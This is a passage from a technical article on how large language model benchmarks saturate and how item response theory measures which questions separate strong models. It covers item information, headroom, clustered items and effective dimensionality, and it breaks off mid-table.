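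| Templates | 14 built from templates, 46 not | No significant difference (p = 0.10) | Few template-based benchmarks |
| Language | 44 English-only, 16 multilingual | English-only more saturated | Multilingual ones are 16 months younger on average |
| Authors | 24 by experts, 18 crowdsourced, 18 mixed or synthetic | Crowdsourced more saturated | Crowdsourced ones are older |
| Known faults | 40 with, 20 without | Those with faults more saturated | They are 21 months older on average |

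The finding on private tests has received the most emphasis. Keeping the questions secret should help if benchmarks saturate because models have seen the answers in training, but Akhtar and colleagues put private test sets first in the slides' list of things that don't prevent saturation. Eight private benchmarks are too few to support such a firm conclusion. If four of the eight were saturated, the true rate among private benchmarks could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 78%, so secrecy might reduce saturation a lot, have no effect or go along with more of it. The data do show that secrecy doesn't always prevent saturation.

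The result for answer formats is firmer because the two groups of benchmarks are about the same size and age. Requiring a model to write out its own answer doesn't seem to keep a benchmark useful for much longer than multiple choice does. But with about thirty benchmarks in each group, the comparison could have missed a moderate advantage.

Akhtar and colleagues attribute the apparent advantage of multilingual benchmarks to their younger age, but the age effect in the simple averages is too weak to explain it. The multilingual benchmarks are about 33 months old on average and the English-only ones about 49 months, and the average index barely rises before a benchmark is five years old. Age alone would probably account for a difference of only a few hundredths in the index. The study therefore leaves open whether multilingual questions help.

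Expert authorship is the one design choice that seems to delay saturation. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of comparable age, and the paper names ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, as examples that have lasted. Yet MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond are also expert-written, and both are saturated. Experts usually write harder questions than crowdworkers do, so the advantage may come from difficulty, and a sufficiently easy test by experts might saturate just as fast. The paper says only that expert design may delay saturation, and that age could also explain the difference.

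Popularity appears to be only weakly related to saturation. Benchmarks with more citations had higher saturation indices, but after adjusting for age the correlation was only 0.22, which could be due to chance (p = 0.12). How often a benchmark appeared in developers' reports was almost unrelated to its index.

### Scores that developers no longer publish

All these results depend on leaderboards, and Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that many are out of date or differ in how they test models. The problem is worst for old benchmarks. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found that GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and other leading models have no published MMLU or MATH-500 score. An index for either benchmark therefore has to use older models, so it may not show whether the newest models are tied or one has taken the lead.

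The same paper warns against treating the missing scores as a sign of saturation in themselves, because a developer may also leave out a benchmark to save money or to make a model look better. MMLU and MATH-500 are also where the Indian models have their strongest results, and like GPQA Diamond they may still separate weaker models.

Even a correct saturation index applies only to the models on the leaderboard at the time. The study's top five models on GPQA Diamond were from 2025, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, and scored from 82.9% to 87.7%. With the benchmark's 198 items, these scores give an index of 0.88. The five highest scores in OpenAI's September 2026 table range from 93.7% to 96.0% and give an index of 0.93, which moves the benchmark from "high" to "very high" saturation.

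## Which questions tell strong models apart

The saturation index rates a benchmark as a whole, but some items are much better than others at separating the top models. The six leading models in OpenAI's September 2026 table made about 67 errors in total on the 198 GPQA Diamond questions, so there are at least about 131 questions that all six got right. Those questions don't help compare these models. Item response theory, introduced earlier in its simplest form, can estimate how much each item helps and at what level of ability.

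### The curve of a single item

The simplest version describes each item only by its difficulty. The two-parameter version adds a discrimination, written a:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(ability − difficulty)))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is still 50%. The discrimination, a, determines how fast that chance rises as ability increases. For a model one unit above the item's difficulty, the chance is 62% if a is 0.5, 73% if a is 1, and 95% if a is 3. When an item's discrimination is very high, nearly all models below its difficulty fail and nearly all models above it succeed.

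This curve runs from 0 to 100%, and many real items don't. A model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. At the other end, even a perfect model may fail an item if the question is ambiguous or the official answer is wrong. The four-parameter version therefore adds a guessing rate c, which is the chance of success for a very weak model, and a feasibility d, which is the highest chance of success the item allows:

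chance of success = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(ability − difficulty)))

If c is 0.25 and d is 0.9, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 57.5% chance, halfway between the two limits.

Researchers estimate all these numbers together from a table of which models solved which items. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so an ability of 3 can only be interpreted relative to the difficulties from the same analysis. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) use such estimates to find questions that are probably mislabelled or ambiguous.

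### Item information

Item information, also called Fisher information, measures how much one item's result narrows the estimate of a model's ability. In the two-parameter version it is

information = a² × p(1 − p)

where p is the model's chance of solving the item. As with the ceiling effect, what counts is the gap between models relative to the chance error. The slope of the curve, a × p(1 − p), determines the gap, and the variance of a single right-or-wrong result is p(1 − p). Information is the square of the slope divided by that variance.

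The product p(1 − p), where p is a model's chance of solving an item, is largest when p is 50%, which happens when the model's ability equals the item's difficulty. If p is 99%, we can predict the result before running the test, so the result adds little information.

| Chance of success | p(1 − p) | Information compared with a 50% item | Items needed to match one 50% item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 100% | 1 |
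| 75% | 0.1875 | 75% | 1.3 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 36% | 2.8 |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 19% | 5.3 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 4% | 25 |

An item that a model solves 99% of the time provides about 1/25 as much information as one it solves half the time. If models can't get the item right by guessing, the same is true of an item solved 1% of the time, so a test can be too hard to tell two models apart, just as it can be too easy.

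The standard error of a model's estimated ability is 1 divided by the square root of the total information from all items. With a discrimination of 1, a hundred items that the model solves half the time give a standard error of 0.2. A hundred items that it solves 99% of the time give a standard error of 1.0, which is too large to separate it from most of its competitors.

Guessing and limited feasibility (a cap on how often any model can solve a question) both reduce the information a question gives. For a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty, a four-option question with a guessing rate of 25% gives 0.15a² of information instead of 0.25a², where a is the question's discrimination. Limited feasibility is a bigger problem for strong models. Suppose strong models solve an ambiguous question 80% of the time. The two-parameter formula gives that question 64% of the maximum information.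 But if 80% is the highest success rate the question allows, a better model would score no higher, and the question gives almost no information.

In real benchmarks, a few items can supply most of the information. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) estimated how much information each item in several safety tests gives about a model of median ability. On three of them, including WMDP-Bio, a test of hazardous biological knowledge, most of the information came from a small number of items with high discrimination, while the vast majority gave very little. The most informative items were close in difficulty to the model's ability.

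A benchmark may also have no items at the level where two models differ. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, estimated item difficulties for 25 benchmarks and looked for gaps between neighbouring difficulties. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME sets, with 30 problems each, the five largest gaps add up to about half of the whole difficulty range. On HumanEval, which has 164 problems, they still cover 42%. The paper proves that if a model improves only within a range narrower than the largest gap, the improvement may not show up in the score at all, however many times the test is repeated. This is a worst case. The logistic curve assumes that a better model does better at every difficulty, and if that is roughly true, scores on items on either side of the gap will reflect some of the improvement.

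### Why discrimination misleads

A highly discriminating item sounds like exactly what a benchmark for top models needs. But discrimination describes how steep the curve is at the item's own difficulty, and two strong models may both be far above that. Here are two invented items and three invented models:

| Model's ability | Item A (discrimination 3, difficulty 0) | Item B (discrimination 1, difficulty 3) |
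|---|---|---|
| −1 (weak) | 4.7% | 1.8% |
| 2.5 (strong) | 99.95% | 37.8% |
| 3.5 (stronger) | 99.997% | 62.2% |

Item A has three times the discrimination of item B and separates the weak model from the two strong ones almost perfectly. But it is useless for comparing the strong models, which differ by about 0.05 percentage points on item A and 24 points on item B.

When a model's ability is above an item's difficulty, raising the item's discrimination makes it more informative only up to a point, because a very steep curve is nearly flat at the model's ability level. In the two-parameter version, information is greatest when the discrimination is about 2.4 divided by the distance between ability and difficulty. For a model three units above the item, the best discrimination is 0.8, which makes the item about 44 times as informative as a discrimination of 3 would.

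*Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang et al., 2025) gives a real example of a highly discriminating item, with an estimated discrimination of 2.62. Given that a scoop of ice cream costs 1,200 lire in Italy and $1.50 in the United States, the model must work out how many dollars a million lire are worth at that rate. A small model from 2023 may well get this wrong, but every leading model should get it right.

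Whether saturation matters depends on which models one is choosing between. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, distinguish "ceiling saturation", where the best two or three models score around 95% or higher, from "discriminative saturation", where most models score above 90%. They argue that only discriminative saturation makes a benchmark obsolete. On one of their own proof-writing tasks, GPT-4.1 scores 35%, DeepSeek 3.1 scores 49% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 94%. The task is excellent for choosing among those three, but, as with ARC-AGI-3, a stronger model would have little room to score above the leader.

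The same limitation affects studies that measure discrimination across a wide range of models. *MetaEval* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used results from 213 models on a public leaderboard and sorted the items of five benchmarks into five groups by a related measure of discrimination. Rankings based on the most discriminating group had an average rank correlation of 0.90 with the full ranking. But the models varied widely in quality, so the high correlation mostly reflects the large gaps between good and bad models.

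Wang and colleagues also recalculated the scores, giving more weight to questions that better distinguish between models. On MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, some of the ten best models moved by up to five places. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the top six kept their ranks. The study has no independent way to determine which ranking of the top ten was right.

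Its more directly useful finding is that MuSR, GPQA and MMLU-Pro all have a high proportion of items with negative discrimination, meaning that better models tend to do worse on them. These items narrow the gap between the scores of strong and weak models, so adding more of them would make a benchmark worse at telling the models apart.

### Headroom above the best model

*Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory* (Vania, Htut and colleagues, 2021) proposed a measure called locally estimated headroom, which is the slope of an item's curve at the ability of the best model tested. The steeper the slope, the greater the advantage a slightly better model would have on that item. In the two-parameter version, headroom is a × p(1 − p), where a is the item's discrimination and p is the best model's chance of success. Information has the same formula with a² in place of a.

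They applied it to 29 language datasets and 18 models, testing each model at five stages of its training. This gave 90 sets of answers of widely varying quality. Quoref, HellaSwag and MC-TACO had the most headroom, while SNLI, MNLI and CommitmentBank had little left. To check whether the measure could predict headroom for stronger models than those in the data, they removed the four strongest models and recalculated the scores. The new headroom scores had a correlation of 0.955 with the original ones, so the result didn't depend heavily on those four models.

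A benchmark doesn't necessarily have much headroom just because people still do much better on it than models. On the 22 datasets with human scores, the correlation between headroom and the human lead over one strong model was 0.21. Hard questions don't guarantee headroom either. In NewsQA, a reading test, about 16% of the questions were too hard for any model to solve, and such questions can't separate models until some model begins to solve them. Vania and colleagues conclude that datasets with many hard examples don't always contain examples that distinguish strong models from weak ones.

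Benchmarks also run out of room for higher scores as models improve, and the researchers recommend repeating the analysis periodically. HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short description, ranked among their top three in 2021 but eighth out of eleven on the same measure in 2025.

### Eleven benchmarks on one scale

That later ranking comes from Zhou and colleagues, who collected answers from 12 models to 41,871 items in 11 benchmarks. Eight of the models were strong at the time, including DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5. The other four, including Vicuna-7B, were small and weak. The researchers added them because strong models alone would have solved too many items.

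They estimated the four-parameter version with PSN-IRT, a method that uses two small neural networks. One network assigns an ability to each model, and the other assigns a difficulty, discrimination, guessing rate and feasibility to each item. The formula turns these into a predicted chance that the model answers the item correctly, and training adjusts both networks until the predictions fit the real answers. On answers held back from training, PSN-IRT was 80% accurate at predicting whether the model was right, compared with about 72% for traditional methods.

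These are the averages for each benchmark, in order of information per item:

| Benchmark | Items | Difficulty | Discrimination | Guessing | Feasibility | Headroom × 1,000 | Information × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 14.2 | 1.4 |
| TheoremQA (applying theorems) | 800 | 0.65 | 1.07 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 14.5 | 1.3 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | −0.84 | 1.20 | 0.24 | 0.89 | 6.7 | 0.8 |
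| MBPP (short programs) | 500 | −0.35 | 1.36 | 0.13 | 0.82 | 7.1 | 0.7 |
| Chinese SimpleQA (facts) | 3,000 | 0.27 | 1.45 | 0.06 | 0.71 | 8.9 | 0.6 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | −1.04 | 1.29 | 0.24 | 0.93 | 4.7 | 0.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 6,511 | −0.60 | 1.38 | 0.17 | 0.87 | 5.7 | 0.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 295 | −1.16 | 1.28 | 0.26 | 0.95 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| HumanEval | 164 | −0.64 | 1.45 | 0.16 | 0.90 | 4.6 | 0.5 |
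| MATH | 5,000 | −0.24 | 1.58 | 0.07 | 0.83 | 5.4 | 0.4 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | −0.79 | 1.53 | 0.15 | 0.92 | 3.8 | 0.4 |

Among these benchmarks, those with higher discrimination tend to give less information per item (Spearman correlation −0.82). MATH and GSM8K have the highest discrimination and the least information, while GPQA Diamond and TheoremQA have the lowest discrimination and the most information. The theory predicts this for models whose ability is about three units above the difficulty of the typical item, where a discrimination of around 0.8 gives the most information.

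A benchmark's total information also depends on how many items it has. By these estimates, the average MMLU question has only a little over half as much information as the average GPQA Diamond question, but MMLU has so many more questions that its total is about 40 times as large. Average information per item also depends on which models took the test. In Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), *Item Response Scaling Laws*, ARC-Challenge has substantially more information per item than HellaSwag, whereas here HellaSwag has slightly more.

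Zhou and colleagues see a lack of hard items as a central problem. They estimate that item difficulties rarely exceed 1.0, while DeepSeek-V3 and other top models have abilities well above 3.0. Leaving aside guessing and feasibility, a model with an ability of 3 has a 99% chance of solving an item with MMLU's average difficulty and discrimination. Such an item would therefore provide 1/25 as much information about that model as about one whose ability matches the item's difficulty.

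The feasibility column gives good reason to doubt that the benchmarks had so few hard items. If GPQA Diamond's average feasibility of 0.64 were right, no model could be expected to score much above 64%, but GPT-6 Astra now scores 96.0%. MATH has an average feasibility of 0.83, but the best models score 98% to 99% on MATH-500, a subset of it. Most of the low-feasibility questions were probably just too hard for the 12 models in the study, although the paper interprets widespread low feasibility in scientific benchmarks as a sign of badly designed questions. Contamination may have helped later models answer some faulty questions.

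When no strong model solves an item, the data can't show whether the item is very difficult or impossible. PSN-IRT can fit that item about equally well with a high difficulty or a low feasibility. If it often assigned a low feasibility to solvable items, it also underestimated their difficulty, and the benchmarks had more headroom than the difficulty estimates suggest.

Other analyses find items with difficulties far above the best model's ability. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) used 1,000 open models and estimated MMLU item difficulties from −5.00 to 7.12, while the models' abilities reached only 3.14. Some items near the top of that range may look hard only because the answer key is wrong. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) estimated difficulties from −2.06 to 5.67 on the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, where average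 accuracy was 17%. It is therefore safer to conclude from the 12-model study that most of its items were too easy for the best models than that hard items were missing.

### Choosing a thousand items

Zhou and colleagues then tested whether a small, well-chosen set of items could rank models better than all 41,871. For comparison they used a ranking based on human preferences, which they combined from two websites, Chatbot Arena and OpenCompass Arena. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau. On all the items together, the strong models' scores had a standard deviation of 3.2 points, and tau was only 0.24. The smaller sets gave these results for the strong models:

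| Selection method | Spread, 400 items | Tau, 400 items | Spread, 1,000 items | Tau, 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.6 points | 0.24 | 3.0 points | 0.24 |
| Clustering | 7.6 points | 0.14 | 6.4 points | 0.24 |
| Discrimination | under 0.7 points | 0.24 | under 0.7 points | 0.38 |
| Information | 5.7 points | 0.71 | 5.5 points | 0.90 |

Selecting questions by discrimination fails, as the theory predicts, because the selected questions divide the models into two groups and barely separate the strong ones from each other. The paper reports a rounded variance of 0.0000 among the strong models, which means a standard deviation below 0.7 points. With the weak models included, the standard deviation on the same kind of selection is about 43 points.

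Clustering groups items by which models solved them and picks representatives from each group. It spreads the strong models' scores even more than selecting items by information does. But its ranking agrees with the human ranking less well than the full set's does at 400 items, and no better at 1,000, so a wide spread of scores does not guarantee a sensible ranking.

The rise from 0.24 to 0.90 is impressive, but it rests on very few models. The reported values, 0.2381 and 0.9048, are 5/21 and 19/21, and 21 is the number of pairs among seven models. The full set of items put 8 of those pairs in the opposite order from the human ranking, and the 1,000 selected items did so for just one. 28% of random orderings would match the human ranking at least as well as the full set did, but only about 1 in 700 would match it as well as the selected items did, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation.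 Still, the seven corrected pairs aren't independent evidence, since moving a single model from last place to first changes six pairs at once.

The researchers also appear to have chosen the items using answers from the same models that they then ranked. For the benchmark analysis, they estimated the item parameters from the complete data, and they report no test on new models. They didn't use the human ranking to select items, so the correct order didn't directly influence the selection. But items that happened to separate these seven models might not separate others. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) uses a stricter design, which selects items using 75% of the models, tests them on the other 25%, and repeats this for 20 random splits.

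The improvement is much smaller when weak models are included. Tau rises only from 0.64 to 0.69, and the standard deviation of the scores falls from 21 points to 6. The tau values imply ten models and 45 pairs, with eight pairs in the wrong order on the full set and seven on the selected items. If the seven strong models are among the ten, all eight errors on the full set are between strong models. If the 1,000 items are also the same in both comparisons, six of the seven errors on the selected items involve a weak model. If both assumptions hold, items that are good for comparing strong models would be worse than average for telling strong models from weak ones.

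Discarding 98% of the items improves the ranking, but not by reducing chance error. With all 41,871 items, the standard error of a score is about 0.2 points, so a spread of 3.2 points is easily large enough to separate most of the strong models. With 1,000 items, the spread grows to 5.5 points, but the standard error is up to 1.6. Measured in standard errors, the full set separates the models better, but it puts them in a different order from the human voters.

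So the selection changed what the score measured. MMLU and HellaSwag make up more than half of all the items, so they weigh heavily in a plain average, while the score on the selected items evidently tracks voters' preferences more closely. Whether this improves the ranking depends on how much one trusts the votes, which may also reflect a model's style.

### How far to trust the estimates

PSN-IRT estimates four parameters for each item from 12 right-or-wrong answers, three per parameter. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, explain that the precision of item estimates depends mainly on how many different models are tested. Asking the same model again may reduce noise, but it doesn't increase the number of models.

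Discrimination is especially hard to estimate from a few models. If every model above a certain ability solves an item and every model below it fails, a steeper curve always fits better, so the estimate never converges, as *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* notes. If all models solve an item or all fail it, the data don't constrain its discrimination. This was the case for 4% of the items in the study by Vania and colleagues.

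Studies disagree about which items discriminate best. Vania and colleagues found that most of the discriminating items were either very easy or very hard, but Zhou and colleagues found that discrimination tends to be lower at both extremes. In both studies, only a few models' answers determine the curve of a very easy or very hard item, so the estimation method may have a large influence there, which may explain the disagreement.

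Estimated guessing rates have a similar weakness. In the PSN-IRT analysis, one four-option psychology question has an estimated guessing rate of 0.75. Zhou and colleagues treat such values as a warning of contamination, but the data include only four weak models, and the estimate could be much the same if three of them answered correctly without contamination.

There is some evidence that 12 models can be enough to estimate difficulty. Sun and colleagues also used 12 for most of their benchmarks and report that the difficulty estimates stayed stable when they left out one model at a time. However, they estimated only difficulty for most items, let each model attempt an item up to 32 times, and chose models with a wide range of ability. Their result supports estimating difficulty from 12 well-chosen models, but not estimating four parameters per item from one answer per model. Zhou and colleagues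 checked stability by repeating their analysis on random subsets of the items, and the new difficulties correlated with the originals at 0.74 to 0.95. Those subsets all used the same 12 models, so the check doesn't test whether the estimates would hold with other models.

Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Laplace-PSN-IRT*, measured the uncertainty more directly. This July 2026 study used the original code and 70% of the data, and added a range of plausible values around each model's ability and each item's difficulty. It then calculated information in two ways, from the single best estimate of each difficulty and as an average over the plausible values. The table gives the share of items with almost no information (less than 0.0001) for models at different points in the range of ability:

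| Position in the range | Ability | Using the best estimate | Averaging over plausible difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −7.43 | 70.2% | 9.3% |
| 25th percentile | −1.64 | 20.9% | 0.0% |
| Median | 1.55 | 44.4% | 0.0% |
| 75th percentile | 3.47 | 63.4% | 0.01% |
| Highest | 6.78 | 88.0% | 6.5% |

Most items give little information about the best model because its ability is far above their difficulty. But the amount depends heavily on the difficulty estimates, which the calculation treats as exact. Suppose an item has a discrimination of 1.5 and an estimated difficulty of 0, and the model's ability is 6. Under the two-parameter formula, the item's information is 0.0003. If its true difficulty were 3, the information would be 0.024, nearly 90 times as much. The same error would matter far less for a model close to the item's level. Information estimates are therefore least reliable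 at the extremes of ability, including the range where people want to compare the strongest models.

The two calculations can also rank items differently. The Spearman correlation between their rankings is 0.28 at the 25th percentile of ability and −0.40 at the 75th, where items that look more informative by one method tend to look less informative by the other. The average still leaves out uncertainty about discrimination, guessing and feasibility, which Mandujano Reyes kept fixed because letting discrimination and difficulty vary together gave badly calibrated predictions.

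The study also reports that only 2 of the 66 pairs among the 12 models are confidently separated. The method probably makes the models' abilities look much less certain than they are. With more than 29,000 items and scores that differ by tens of points, it isn't credible that the data barely separate Vicuna-7B from DeepSeek-V3, as this result implies. In the paper's calibration check, predictions that combined both sources of uncertainty were also underconfident.

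For choosing items, averaging over plausible difficulties beat the best-estimate method in 8 of 10 comparisons, but neither reliably beat random selection. With 1,000 items and models scored by plain accuracy, tau was 0.69 for the best-estimate method, 0.87 for averaging and about 0.89 for random selection. The target was the models' ability ranking from the full set of items, not the human ranking. This favors random selection, because a random sample tends to resemble the full set.

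This doesn't contradict the earlier experiment, in which the selected items did well because they ordered at least seven of the 21 pairs differently from the full set. Mandujano Reyes couldn't repeat the comparison with human preferences because the public arenas had retired several of the old models.

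## How the variety and representativeness of questions affect separation

Item information describes one question at a time, but a question's value also depends on what else is in the benchmark. A hundred rewordings of one question may add little information beyond the original. Questions can vary in difficulty, in the skills they test and in surface form (the wording, names, numbers or language used to present the problem), and each kind of variety affects separation differently.

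### A spread of difficulty

Take two benchmarks with 100 items each, all with a discrimination of 1 and no guessing. In the first, every item has a difficulty of 0. The second has 20 items at each of −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. The table gives the total information from each benchmark and the smallest difference in ability that would be statistically significant between two models near that level:

| Models' ability | Information, all at 0 | Information, spread | Smallest significant gap, all at 0 | Smallest significant gap, spread |
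|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 9.9 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 10.5 | 9.6 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 7.5 | about 2.1 | 1.0 |

The concentrated benchmark separates models with an ability near 0 much better, and the spread one would need about 250 items to match it. Of the spread benchmark's 100 items, the 40 at difficulties −4 and 4 supply only 7% of its information at ability 0. At an ability of 4, however, the concentrated benchmark would need more than 400 items to match the spread one.

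A benchmark with questions of varied difficulty can separate models over a wider range of ability, but less precisely at any one level. It also stays useful for longer. If the ability of the best models rises from 0 to 4, the benchmark with concentrated difficulty loses 93% of its information about them, while the one with varied difficulty loses 24%.

The simple standard error formula understates the spread benchmark's precision. A model with an ability of 0 scores 50% on either benchmark, and the formula gives a standard error of 5 points for both. On the spread benchmark, chance in the model's answers would by itself give a standard error of only 3.1 points. The formula's figure is higher because it also includes variation in difficulty between items, which a paired comparison largely removes.

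*How Many Items Do You Really Need?*, a Stanford course project by Katupputhur Ramprasath, compared the two designs on real benchmarks. One method picked items at evenly spaced difficulties, and another picked the items with the most information at an ability of 0. With 5% of the items in a 565-item version of MMLU, the rank correlation with the full ranking was 0.92 for the spread selection, 0.96 for the concentrated selection and 0.78 for a random selection. It makes sense that the concentrated selection did best, because the models' abilities had a standard deviation of only 0.66, so most of them were near the level it targeted. But some of the estimated discriminations exceed 100, which is implausibly high and suggests that the information estimates are unreliable.

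### The effective number of questions

Benchmark makers often produce items in groups, by filling in a template, rewording a question or asking several questions about one text. Such items aren't independent, so each extra one adds less information. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the standard correction:

effective number of items = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of items, m is the average group size, and ρ (the intraclass correlation) measures how strongly results within a group are correlated. Every item counts in full if ρ is 0, and each group counts as only one item if ρ is 1. Even a weak correlation matters when groups are large. If ρ is 0.1, a set of 1,000 items counts as about 526 independent items in groups of ten and about 294 in groups of 25.

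Another way to make the correction is to adjust the standard error directly. The clustered standard error that Miller recommends starts from the usual one and adds a term for every pair of items in the same group:

SE² (clustered) = SE² (usual) + (1/n²) × sum of (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

where s_i and s_j are the model's marks on the two items and s̄ is its average mark. When a model gets both items right or both wrong, the product is positive and the error grows. When results within groups are unrelated, the positive and negative products roughly cancel out.

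Miller's measurements and those in *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, show how much this matters in practice. The last two columns follow from the published figures:

| Benchmark | What a group shares | Items per group | Independent items per group | Effective number of items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-H (reading) | A passage | 3.3 | 2.8 | about 2,900 of 3,498 |
| MGSM (mathematics) | A problem, in ten languages | 10 | 2.8 | about 710 of 2,500 |
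| DROP (reading) | A passage | 16 | 1.8 | about 1,030 of 9,622 |
| DiagnosticIQ | A maintenance rule | 45 | 1.1 | about 130 of several thousand |

On DiagnosticIQ, a model that could apply a rule in one question could nearly always apply it in the other questions based on that rule. At a score of 75%, the 95% range is therefore ±7.5 points, compared with ±1.2 points under the simple formula, which treats questions as independent. Three leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored within one point of each other. A paired comparison that treated each rule as one observation found no significant difference in any of the four closest pairs of top models.

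Surface variety sometimes adds information. Ten translations of an MGSM problem provide nearly as much information as three separate problems, because models sometimes solve a problem in one language and fail it in another. Ten different problems would still measure mathematical skill more precisely. Akhtar and colleagues found no significant effect of templates on their saturation index, but the index is calculated as if related items were independent, so it can't reflect the information lost when items overlap.

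The clustered standard error has limits too. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, it was unreliable on small benchmarks, just like the simple formula.

Similar wording is also an imperfect guide to which items are redundant, because two items with very different wording may separate the same models. *Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (2025) measures redundancy both by the similarity of two items' texts and by the correlation between models' results on them. Only the second measure can detect redundancy between items that are worded differently.

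### Categories that rank models alike

A benchmark may cover many subjects and still measure little more than one ability. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, estimated how many independent differences between models a set of scores contains. They broke the variation between models down into uncorrelated directions and calculated an effective dimensionality:

ED = (sum of λ)² / (sum of λ²)

where λ is the amount of variation in each direction. If all tasks rank the models in the same way, a single direction holds all the variation and ED is 1. If four directions hold equal shares, it is 4. With shares of 80% and 20%, it is about 1.5.

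The six benchmarks on a popular leaderboard of open models had an ED of 1.7. Two of them, BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro, had a correlation of 0.96, so the leaderboard's average in effect counted the same thing twice. The scores for MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects had an ED of only 1.1. BigCodeBench, a set of practical programming tasks, had an ED of 29 when Sha and Zhao analysed individual items. Random variation in right-or-wrong results inflates that figure, and only eight or nine directions stood out from noise, but that is still far more than for most benchmarks. Sha and Zhao conclude that differences in task structure create more independent variation than differences in topic.

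*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports a similar pattern for 16 AI agent systems. One direction explained 67.1% of the variation in their benchmark scores but only 32.0% of the variation in their results on individual tasks. The second figure is lower partly because the tasks really do vary and partly because single results are noisy, and that noise averages out in a benchmark score. Within many benchmarks, a few tasks could reproduce the order of the systems, with rank correlations from 0.75 on CyberGym to 0.99 on WideSearch. But the researchers chose those tasks after seeing the results, so this doesn't show that anyone could have picked them in advance.

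Low dimensionality is acceptable in a test of one skill. Sha and Zhao call it a strength of MATH, and MMLU-Pro's thousands of questions all help measure the ability its subjects share. Low dimensionality becomes a problem when someone takes the number of subjects as evidence of breadth.

The agreement between benchmarks also depends on which models are compared. MATH and MuSR had a correlation of about 0.50 across 4,576 models, but −0.64 in a selected group of 188. According to Sha and Zhao, the correlation reverses because larger models do better on both benchmarks, which hides the opposite pattern within the group of 188. When two scores have a correlation of r, no weighted average of them can have a correlation above √((1 + r)/2) with both. For r = −0.64, that limit is 0.42, so a combined ranking of the 188 models can't closely match the rankings on both benchmarks.

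### Ties between models with different strengths

Suppose a benchmark has 500 programming questions and 500 law questions. Model P solves 90% of the programming questions and 70% of the law questions, and model Q does the reverse. Each half separates them by 20 points, or about eight standard errors, but both score 80% overall. Adding more questions in the same proportions wouldn't break the tie, because the true averages are equal.

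The item response curves introduced earlier can't represent such a pair, since they give the model with the higher ability a better chance on every item. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, used a latent space item response model (LSIRM), which also accounts for how well a particular model suits a particular item:

log-odds of success = model's overall level + item's easiness − distance between model and item

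The method uses the results to estimate a position for each model and item on a two-dimensional map. Models are placed near the items they solve more often than their overall performance would predict.

Luo and colleagues analyzed the results of 1,348 open models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard. A version of Phi-3 solved 3,253 items, and a version of Llama trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 solved 3,239. This difference of 14 items is about 0.3 standard errors, but the two models differed on 2,158 items, with one right and the other wrong. The Phi model solved 92.0% of the items on adjective order, compared with 56.0% for the Llama model. On geometric shapes, the Phi model solved 21.6% and the Llama model 55.6%. With 250 items per task, both gaps are more than eight standard errors.

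Such patterns reflect more than chance. In a separate analysis of 100 models, the map improved predictions of held-out results, even after controlling for each model's average performance by task and correct answer. The improvement appeared in all ten overlapping splits of the data.

Some of the differences may have little to do with the skills the benchmark is supposed to test. Within several tasks, items on the map grouped by their correct answer, such as "Yes" or "No". Luo and colleagues estimated how much of each model's score came from doing better on items with particular answers, then removed that part. The Phi model fell from 396th to 814th place, and the DeepSeek model rose from 344th to 97th. The median change was 61 places.

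It isn't clear that the adjusted ranking is better. When Luo and colleagues let the tendencies differ by task, the median change in rank was only 22 places. In another experiment with 17 models, a similar adjustment reduced the rank correlation with an alternative scoring of the same questions from 0.98 to 0.88. The analysis is good evidence that near-equal scores can hide large differences, but it doesn't establish which of the two models should rank higher.

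### Selecting questions for coverage

If variety in skills is useful, one might build a short benchmark by choosing items that cover as many skills as possible. Wang, Ying and colleagues (2025) tried to do this in *EffiEval* without using other models' scores. Their method runs a benchmark through one model, usually the small Llama 3.1 8B, and records which of its neurons (internal units) contribute most to each answer. It then repeatedly picks the item that adds the most neurons not yet covered. This relies on the assumption that different neurons correspond to different skills.

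To test separation, the researchers selected 100 items in each of 50 runs and calculated the range of scores each of 17 models received. They counted two models as separated if their 95% ranges didn't overlap, a measure borrowed from the benchmark Arena-Hard. The first three rows give the share of model pairs separated. The last row gives the share of items selected in any of five EffiEval runs that were selected in all five.

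| | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
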